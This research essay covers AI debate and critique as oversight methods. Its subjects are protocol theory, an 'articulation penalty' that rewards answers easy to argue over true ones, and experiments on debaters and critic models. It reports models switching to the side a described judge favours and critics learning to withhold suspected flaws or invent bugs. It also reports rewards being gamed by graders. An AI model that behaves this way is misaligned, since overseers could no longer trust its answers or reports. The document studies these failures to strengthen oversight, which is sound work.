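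This would matter less if nearly everything a model knew had a short, stable argument behind it. Barnes thinks exceptions are easy to find and cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated texts. Such a model might have good reasons for its translation of a sentence, but they would be spread thinly across everything it has read. Barnes adds that such cases may be rare. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

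Another hope is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where an error was if there were one. In the RSA-2048 example, debaters with some mathematical training can quickly tell whether a step in the proof of the test is correct, but they cannot tell which range contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference could accept the long proof and reject the false argument, but nobody has found one. Barnes points out that even such a protocol would not cover everything a model knows, because a model may know things for which it has no argument that a person could understand.

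Diagnosis A could fail at any of these points. If the only argument for it compares thousands of records and depends on nearly all the comparisons being right, the argument is unstable. If the model can't answer questions about individual records, it doesn't meet another of the theorem's conditions, that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly. If the pattern has no description in human terms, the model has nothing to break into subclaims. More independent evidence would help only with the first problem.

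### Checking one paper or fifty

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present a simpler protocol for the same stable problems and calculate how much checking those problems need. In their example, an AI agent, Alice, has written a social science paper. Alice says that a statistical assumption in the paper is justified because most published studies on the subject support it. Another model, Bob, looks for errors.

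Suppose there are 99 studies and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If most of the 99 do not, at most 49 can support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has roughly a one in four chance of finding an error. Eleven random checks would find at least one error about 96% of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 studies support the assumption, a single error would overturn the majority. One random check would find that error only 2% of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 studies to be sure. Under the protocol, he can instead show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses even if all 50 studies do support the assumption.

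The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. It starts from the sets of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them at once, which are called sensitive blocks. In the first case, any 17 of the 66 studies form such a block. In the second, each of the 50 studies is a block by itself. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

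ρ = minimum of Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block

Bob then checks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she is wrong about form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting studies, a weight of 1/17 for each gives a ρ of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting studies, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Li and colleagues show that ρ is the same quantity as the stability in prover-estimator debate.

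Alice may have to break the chosen subclaim down further. If this happens d times before the judge can decide, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in a single run is at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching it reliably takes a number of runs that grows with ρᵈ. The table compares three arguments, each with three levels of the same kind, and gives the scale of the number of runs needed rather than an exact count.

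| Argument at each level | ρ | Scale of the cost, ρ³ | Final claims in the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims said to be true, majority needed | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims said to be true, majority needed | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 30 subclaims, all needed | 30 | 27,000 | 27,000 |

In the last row, debate saves nothing compared with checking every final claim. When an argument depends on every step, Bob can do no better than to choose steps at random.

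The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Bob doesn't need to estimate any probabilities or know which subclaims are false, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's best strategy could depend on the prover's. The guarantees also hold for every question, not just on average. But the protocol covers the same kinds of problem, so an honest debater still cannot defend an answer that has no stable argument.

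Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols cannot do much better under their assumptions. A checker that must be right at least 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgements, which is 58 for the first row of the table. This count includes judgements that Bob predicts as well as those the judge makes, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate. That protocol requires very little of the judge, but the debaters have to work through the whole argument.

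The proof treats the judge as a black box. A protocol can question the judge and see the answers, but it cannot use knowledge of how the judge reaches them. The proof also assumes that the final claims are all different questions, since otherwise one judgement could settle several of them. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have obtained much stronger protocols by using the internal structure of the computation that does the checking. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would mean something like reading the code that a person's judgement runs on. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge might help.

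### Learning what convinces the judge

All these guarantees describe what debaters could achieve with the right strategy. Lechner and colleagues ask whether debaters can learn that strategy in training. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards at first. They see a series of questions, argue about each one, and learn only the judge's verdict, not the true answer.

In one of their examples, a single question has two possible answers and two possible arguments. If the debater who proposes an answer uses the good argument, the judge always reaches the truth. If the proposer uses the useless argument, the judge accepts whatever the opponent says. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the useless argument. If it does, and the opponent agrees with it, the judge accepts the wrong answer. The proposer then has no reason to try anything else,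 because it wins every debate with that answer.

An opponent that wanted to win would normally disagree. But in the worst case, the proposer has the good argument and the opponent loses whatever it says. Agreeing therefore counts as no worse than disagreeing if researchers judge an opponent's strategy only by its worst-case losses. Lechner and colleagues address this by counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided. An opponent trained to minimise these losses disagrees with the useless argument, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however many debates there are.

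This fix doesn't always work. Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which opposing debaters, each following an optimal strategy in this improved sense, can be wrong about half the time. Two debaters that cooperate to learn what the judge wants make at most one mistake. The cases are artificial, so they are weak evidence of how often real training would fail, but they show that an honest debater may have a winning strategy that it never learns by competing.

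The judge's own errors make learning harder still. If cooperating debaters can learn from a perfect judge with at most d mistakes (d here is not the number of levels), then k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes over the long run. Occasional wrong verdicts could therefore do far more damage in debate training than the same number of wrong labels would in ordinary training. This strengthens the case for restricting debate to claims that the judge can settle reliably, but that restriction excludes still more of what a model knows.

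### The price of refusing true answers

Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol put soundness first. They can reject a true answer without accepting a false one, provided the judge rules correctly on the final claims and the conclusion follows from those claims. The second condition matters in the hospital example because the true statements in the argument for diagnosis B don't establish B for this patient. If the doctor treats a match with the textbook as proof of B, the theorems don't protect against a wrong diagnosis.

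Suppose the doctor is stricter and accepts a diagnosis only when the argument for it is conclusive, so she never accepts a false one. As before, the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the doctor accepts B 80% of the time when it is true. She never accepts A, because the model has no argument for it. By the earlier formula, A earns 0.7 × 0 = 0 and B earns 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.24.

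Training therefore still favours B, even with a perfectly sound judge. Such a judge never rewards a false answer, but it also gives no reward for an answer the model believes but cannot argue for. A would be the better choice only if the doctor accepted it at least 35% of the time when it is true. A reward above 0.24 for saying "I don't know" would stop the model from offering B, but the doctor would still not hear about A.

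With these invented figures, the doctor accepts a correct diagnosis for 24% of such patients and accepts none for the other 76%. A doctor who followed the model's belief would be right for 70% and wrong for 30%. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis does and what the hospital can do without a diagnosis. Refusing to decide does little harm if a further test would settle the question, but it may do a great deal if treatment can't wait.

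The penalty will also vary between fields. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions may divide into those that depend on every step being right, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, as in much of science. Software could check the proofs, and prover-estimator debate could deal with the rest. But some questions fit neither group. A contract can fail because of one misplaced comma, so an argument that every clause is correct is unstable. Software cannot check the contract either, because deciding what it means takes human judgement.

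Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or stable enough for debate to verify. For those decisions, they say, supervisors need either to identify kinds of argument whose errors debaters can reliably find, or to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each case.

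## What debate experiments show about answers that are hard to argue for

A debate experiment can reveal an articulation penalty only if the debaters choose their own answers and sometimes know things they cannot argue for. The best-known experiments lack at least one of these features, because researchers designed them to test whether debate helps a judge reach the truth. They still show how often true answers win, and a few show what debaters do when the answer they believe is not the one most likely to win.

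### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each round they could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were students from a university debating team. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A proper scoring rule determined the judge's score, with a small deduction for every extra round. Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

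| Who argued | Judge's accuracy, debate | Judge's accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Adding an opponent helped judges when people argued but made no clear difference when GPT-4 did, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. In consultancies, which have no opponent, judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong one, compared with 60% when a person did.

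This design could hardly have detected a penalty, because the debaters did not choose their answers and what they knew came from a text they could quote. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the story almost certainly contained the evidence. They did exclude questions that one or two sentences would settle, so debaters had to combine evidence. But only 4% of the judges' mistakes in human debates involved an answer that readers had to infer or guess from beyond the text. In 46% of those mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

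Michael and colleagues say they have not shown that debate succeeds at "extracting *all* of the knowledge held by debaters". On some questions, both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, and the debate would end in a stalemate. They hope the judge would then stay uncertain rather than become confident in a wrong answer. But their judges were slightly overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

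Even a perfectly cautious judge would not remove the penalty. A debater's score in this experiment was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to its answer. A true answer that ends in a stalemate, at 50%, therefore scores −1, while an answer the judge considers 80% likely scores about −0.32. A debater free to choose its answer would prefer the second, even if it were false.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task with language models as debaters. They made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several arguments and keeping the most promising one, and found that both human and model judges became more accurate. But the debaters could again quote from a text that the judge had not seen. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can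 read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. A model that has learned a pattern from thousands of medical records could not help a judge in this way, because it has no passage to quote.

### Letting the debater pick an answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks. Some relied on an article that only the debaters could read, while in the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

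On questions about an article hidden from the judges, most judges did better with a debate than without one, but they did best when they could read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters. Debate helped least on these questions, which are closer to the hospital's problem because the debaters' advantage lies in skill or knowledge that they cannot quote.

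The same experiment included open debates, in which one debater defended the answer it had picked and the other had to oppose it. The first debater picked the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Compared with open consultancy, adding an opponent greatly lowered f, how often the judge accepted wrong answers, but also somewhat lowered t, how often the judge accepted right ones.

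However, the researchers asked the model each question directly, treated its reply as its pick, and then looked up a debate they had already run in which the model defended that answer. The model had no chance to choose an answer that was easier to defend. The open debates therefore measure how well a model does before a judge when it defends what it believes, but they cannot show whether it would abandon those beliefs to win.

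The existing transcripts record the model's own answer, the correct answer and the verdict for each question, so researchers could collect the cases where the model was right and lost. If those cases were concentrated in particular subjects, that would be a first indication of where true answers are hard to argue for. All five debaters that the researchers compared were more persuasive on average when defending correct answers than wrong ones, but correct answers could still be at a disadvantage on some kinds of question.

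### Beliefs recorded before the debate

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* comes closer to testing the penalty because it measured what the models believed and then asked them which side they wanted to defend. The study began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. It asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. It then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, which left 145.

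Before each debate or consultancy, the researchers told the model to convince a judge whom they described as likely to disagree with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might face a vindictive judge who sympathised with vigilantes. All four models often chose to defend the side the described judge would prefer. When the researchers asked the same question without describing the judge, the models rarely departed from their beliefs.

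Expecting a verdict can therefore change the answer a model gives, even without any training on verdicts. Adding an opponent did not reliably prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The models were responding to the judge's supposed opinions, however, not to how easily they could defend each side. This sycophancy shows that models will give up a stated belief to win, but not whether they would do so because the other side is easier to argue.

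To compare persuasiveness, the researchers had every model defend both sides against every other model. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no description of a personality. All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. At face value, this suggests that a reward for winning would usually encourage a model to keep its belief, and that a model that switched sides to please the imagined judge lowered its chances with the real one.

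But the judge may have already agreed with the models. It chose the same side of a question in about 78% of consultancies and 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, so its own views probably mattered a great deal. If chatbots with similar training tend to share moral views, a debater defending its own belief would often be defending the judge's too. The researchers did not compare the judge's views with the debaters', so their data don't rule this out.

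The remaining result fits that explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments written by a single model, one for that model's own belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It consistently preferred the arguments against the model's belief and found them clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to include more evidence and examples. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. A simpler possibility is that a model has to work harder to defend a less obvious position.

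Either way, a developer who rewarded these models for winning would favour the side they believed, while one who scored their arguments for clarity and evidence would favour the opposite side. Developers who use such scores in place of verdicts could therefore penalise models for arguing what they believe, which the verdicts alone would not do. However, the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have given up anything they knew.

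### Training models to debate

The experiments so far instructed models to debate but did not train them to do it. Anthropic (2023) described an early project to train debaters that also trained the judge on questions with known answers. The judge read the whole debate instead of following one disputed point at a time. This made the process less fragile, but it also made some questions very resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps others impossible.

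In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model to debate the questions about hidden stories. They first trained a calibrated judge, because in an earlier study the model judging consultancies had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Michael reports in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only method they tested in which better debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But the debaters again had to defend assigned answers, so the training could not reveal a penalty.

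*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* reports that its researchers knew of no earlier published work that trained debaters free to choose their position. Debate training with a weak judge made their model's solutions to mathematics problems more accurate. The solutions ended up more accurate than those of a model trained by consultancy, but less accurate than those of a model rewarded for correctness. The researchers showed results from only one random seed and spent more effort on the debate instructions than on the consultancy ones.

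In a more striking example of answers following the reward, Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems and then trained it by debate as usual. At first the model complied, sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction, and its accuracy rose to about the same peak as without it. They suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. The same pressure would do harm where a textbook's answer is wrong but easier to defend than the right one. This is rare in mathematics problems, because a correct solution usually includes the argument for it.

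Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories, and stronger models checked the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match those checks and updated the prover with reinforcement learning after every fifth training round. They conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to models trained this way, and describe the models as settling into strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information.

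Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, that the models mostly failed to learn the game. The prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% with the smallest model. In a sample debate, the prover's claims had little to do with one another, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story. The prover had not learned to exploit anything, so these results don't show that dishonesty pays.

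Guan and Hou say that scale alone does not explain the failure, but they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable rewards among its likely causes. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They did not construct hidden errors to test the protocol's main purpose, and they did not measure beliefs. Their experiment suggests that training may never find a good strategy even when one exists, as do Lechner and colleagues' theoretical examples. The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether a capable prover would abandon answers that have no stable argument.

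### When the judge is a person

Most recent experiments use a model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each assigned one statement to defend. Each of the 507 human participants took part in only one session. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

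| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. In consultancy, people's accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. Accuracy rose from 46% to 65% when the researchers combined the votes of several people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to the confident ones.

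The comparison between people and models is less direct than the title suggests. The models in the table already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had less room to rise and more room to fall. Carro and colleagues also gave models false beliefs through their instructions, which made their starting accuracy similar to people's. With these beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after a debate (from 13% to 8%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. However, a model that resists the evidence may just be following its instructions, which isn't a reason that applies to a person who is mistaken about supersonic aircraft.

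For the articulation penalty, the human accuracy of 57.6% matters more than the improvement. The debater with the true statement won only slightly more often than the one with the false statement. If a debater could choose between two answers, A and B, and thought A had a 0.7 probability of being true, it would win 0.7 × 0.576 + 0.3 × 0.424, or about 53% of the time, by defending A with this judge, and 47% by defending B. If a better argument for B raised its chance of winning by just over three points, whether or not B was true, the debater would do better to defend B. With GPT-5.2's accuracy of 90.4%, the better argument would have to add about 16 points. But GPT-5.2 could answer most of these questions without a debate, and supervisors need debate for the questions they cannot answer.

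Using only confident verdicts would make the reward more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only human judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgements remained. True answers that are hard to argue for would probably be among the first removed, since a judge has little reason to be confident about them. Filtering verdicts this way might therefore also increase the articulation penalty.

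### An experiment that would measure the penalty

A direct test needs a model that is reliably right for reasons it cannot give. Researchers could create one with the method Plunkett, Atkinson and their colleagues used to study self-knowledge. The researchers would invent a disease, choose random weights for five test results, and train a model on thousands of patient records whose diagnoses follow those weights. Before running the test, they would check that the model diagnoses new patients accurately but cannot report the weights.

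They would also need a second model that diagnoses equally well and can report its weights. This should be possible, because Atkinson and colleagues got much more accurate reports by training only a model's earlier layers. The judge would receive a few dozen past cases and a short textbook with a simpler rule that usually gives the right diagnosis. A model that can state its weights could use those cases to show the judge that the weights fit the facts. The important patients are those for whom the hidden weights point to diagnosis A and the textbook points to diagnosis B.

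Before any training on verdicts, the researchers would record each model's belief about every patient, using its output probabilities, repeated answers and a probe. They would then have each model argue for both diagnoses in turn and count how often the judge accepts a diagnosis when it is true and when it is false. These counts would give them t and f, which they would use in the formula to predict which answers should change.

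During training, the models would then choose which diagnosis to defend. Some copies would be trained by consultancy and others by debate. In the debates, both sides would speak at the same time, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found a strong advantage for whoever spoke second. Other copies would be trained on correctness alone, to show how much the answers change without a judge.

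The main measurement is how often a model that believed A before training offers B afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens for 30% of the important patients when the model cannot report its weights and for 8% when it can. The 22-point difference would be the effect of the missing explanation. Counting wrong answers would not isolate this effect, because both models could also become less accurate by learning tricks that work on the judge.

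The researchers would measure beliefs again after training, outside the debate:

| Answer offered to the judge | Belief measured afterwards | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Still A | Still A | The penalty was too small to change the answer |
| Changed to B | Still A | The model kept the knowledge but stopped reporting it |
| Changed to B | Changed to B | The model lost the knowledge, or the measurement picks up the rewarded answer |

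They could tell apart the two possibilities in the last row by retraining the model on a few dozen correct diagnoses. If it quickly became accurate again for patients unlike those in the examples, it had probably kept what it learned from the archive.

Knowledge about invented diseases may differ from what a model learns from ordinary text, so the researchers should repeat the test on real records with known outcomes. They could not be sure that no explanation exists in those cases, but they could ask specialists to look for one.

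A cheaper pilot could select among many sampled answers instead of training, as Arcadia Alignment did. If the judge's favourites included B more often than the model's unselected answers did, the reward would be favouring B, as predicted. Arcadia Alignment's full version, with critiques and rebuttals, cost about $500 per question, but a pilot without them would need far fewer samples.

Selection cannot show whether a habit learned on some questions spreads to others, but there is reason to expect that it would. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their mathematics problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. The full experiment should therefore include patients for whom the model could have defended A, to see whether it has started to answer B for them too.

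## Critics that detect a flaw but cannot point to it

Like the hospital's model, a critic may recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to tell the judge what is wrong with it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing how well a model writes answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and states what is wrong with the bad ones.

### Telling and stating

The main task was to summarise what a passage says about a given topic. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries, judge them and criticise them, so that whatever it knew when judging a summary should also have been available when criticising it. They then put the three abilities on one scale by asking how good a summary each would produce:

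- **Generation (G):** the model writes one summary.
- **Discrimination (D):** the model writes two summaries and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** the model writes two summaries and a critique of each. A person checks the critiques and keeps the summary with the less serious confirmed flaw.

D − G measures how much the model can improve its work by recognising its own bad summaries, and C − G measures how much a person can improve it with the help of the critiques. D − C compares the model's private judgement with what it can communicate to a person. On this scale, choosing at random between two summaries scores 50% and choosing perfectly scores 75%. With hypothetical scores of 65% for discrimination and 60% for critique, D − C would be five percentage points.

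D − C is a fairly direct measure of knowledge a model can't put into words, because both terms come from the same model on the same task. If choosing summaries by the model's private judgement gives better results than choosing by its critiques, the judgement must draw on something the critiques leave out. Saunders and colleagues compare this to people who can tell cats from dogs at a glance but can't explain why a certain photograph of a cat does not show a dog.

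On summaries, this gap was positive and stayed about the same across five increasingly capable models. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the critiques still lagged behind the models' ability to detect flaws. The gap was positive on a type of logic puzzle but negative on addition and reading comprehension. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, though on reading comprehension it moved the other way. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that nobody could yet say whether it would close.

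A negative gap does not mean that a model can state more than it knows, because a person checked every critique. The model could suggest a doubtful flaw and let the checker decide, but its private judgement had no such help. A positive gap can also mislead, because the model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws without noticing a flaw in this one. Part of the gap also came from allowing the model only one critique. When people saw eight critiques of each summary, they chose better, though still not as well as the model did privately.

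The ratings used as ground truth were also incomplete. People found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they saw its critiques. The models had learned to critique only by imitating people, without the reinforcement learning that later critics received. The result is best read as early evidence that the gap exists, and we can infer little about current models from its size.

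### Flaws that models notice and leave out

Elasky and colleagues later found that models that solved 60–74% of problems could correctly judge 76–91% of proposed solutions. This gap resembles D − G, but guessing would get half of the judgements right, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

*MMPCBench* (2026) gave multimodal models inputs containing errors and compared their reasoning with their final responses. On average, the models detected 47% of the errors while reasoning but only 28% in their responses, and 46% of the criticisms in the reasoning never reached the user. That share was 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 63% for GLM-4.6V, although the models differed much less in how well they noticed errors. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) found that 15 models seldom pointed out a false premise on their own, but did so much more often when the prompt told them to check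 for errors.

The models in *MMPCBench* had already put these flaws into words, and those in the premise study could often do so when asked. A critic could therefore express much of what it leaves out. To find what it cannot express, researchers have to grade the verdict and the reasons separately. *RealCritic* (2025) shows that an earlier benchmark counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was right, and so gave credit to poor critiques.

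### What a critic is paid for

Training can widen the gap between what a critic detects and what it reports. Suppose a critic earns 1 point when the judge confirms a flaw it reports, loses 1 when the judge does not, and earns 0 for reporting nothing. Suppose also that the judge never confirms a flaw that isn't there, and that the critic is 80% sure an answer is flawed.

If a critic's suspicions are right 80% of the time, it might gain 1 point when the judge confirms a reported flaw and lose 1 point when the judge doesn't. When the critic can show the flaw clearly enough for the judge to confirm a real one 90% of the time, reporting it earns 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44 points on average. When it can say only that something seems wrong, and the judge confirms a real flaw 40% of the time, reporting it earns 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36 points. The critic will therefore learn not to report suspicions it can't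 explain, even though 80% of them are right. Without the deduction, it would report them, but it would also report every passing doubt.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to review computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, following instructions to favour accurate, complete and concise critiques and mark down nitpicking. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained on its predictions.

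The critic worked well. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Contractors who rechecked such answers without a critique lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time.

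But the critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did, with people who worked with it in between. Critiques with more claims were generally more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance would be best for training.

Without a search for longer critiques, the trained critic made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the serious problems, as if it were dropping correct suspicions. The paper attributes this partly to caution and partly to the critic having had less training than ChatGPT. The critic made fewer false claims and missed fewer serious problems than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, so caution probably explains less of the result than it first seems to.

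The planted bugs are a bigger limitation here. Each came with a written description, so the critic trained mostly on flaws that someone had already explained. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but did not study such cases.

### Critics of critics

Developers could instead reward a critic for the right verdict, whatever reasons it gives. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a critic read a mathematical proof, listed its flaws and gave it a score of 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and an expert's. The paper notes that a critic could therefore invent the flaws in a bad proof and still earn full reward for correctly scoring it 0.

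They fixed this by training a critic of critics, which they call a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score, and gives the critique a quality score of its own. The proof critic's reward then became:

reward = format × accuracy of the score × quality of the critique

Format is 1 if the critique is laid out as required and 0 if not. On proofs kept out of training, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The model became better at stating flaws but not at telling good proofs from bad, as we would expect if Saunders and colleagues' gap were closing. However, the critic was trained to get high grades from the same meta-verifier that measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader rewards.

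Multiplying by quality also changes what a critic should do when it can't find the flaw it suspects. Take a critic that is 80% sure a proof deserves 0 and otherwise expects it to deserve 1. Assume the meta-verifier gives 0 to a critique with an invented flaw and 1 to a correct finding that there is none. The critic's expected rewards are then:

| What the critic does | Accuracy of the score alone | Accuracy times quality |
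|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and invents a flaw | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gives 1 and reports no flaw | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the new reward, a critic that believes a proof is wrong but cannot point to the flaw does best to approve it. This articulation penalty seems to have done little harm here, because scores did not become less accurate, as they would have if the critic had often sensed flaws it could not name. People can usually point to the step where a proof goes wrong.

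The same bias could enter the training data. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human graders with an automatic procedure. The critic examined each new proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. A proof with no confirmed flaws was labelled correct. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a field where flaws are harder to name, this procedure would train the next critic to accept them.

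### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues used five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, without training the critics. In proposer-critic debate, the format they used, one copy of the stronger model proposes a solution and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic is free to approve the solution.

The table shows how much better the judge did in debate than in consultancy, measured in macro-F1. This score out of 100 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, first in consultancy and then in debate.

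| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

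The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. The first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, which made the judge better at assessing the proposer's defence alone.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions: it must judge answers better than the unaided judge does, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Another model labelled the judges' behaviour, and no person checked its labels.

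Another test supports the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with one as strong as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge did much better without help.

Rebuttals barely helped the judges. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the proposed answer and the critic's opening. In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, without improving accuracy. These results cover only judging, and rebuttals might still matter in training, where a model can adapt to the replies it expects.

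### Reasons or a bare verdict

If the opening accounts for a debate's whole effect, its content matters. Elasky and colleagues publish three debates in full, and the openings differ a great deal.

The opening speech in the Qwen debate gives five worked tests of a program that should build a tree from two numbers, then concludes that there are no bugs. One of the tests is wrong. While preparing its next speech, the critic realised that the program accepts numbers for which no tree exists. It kept defending the program because it was under instructions not to change position. Its reasoning stayed in the transcript, and the proposer replied to it in the next speech. The judge then found a failing case of its own and rejected the program. In their summary, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with arguing for this flaw, but in the transcript it argues that the program is correct.

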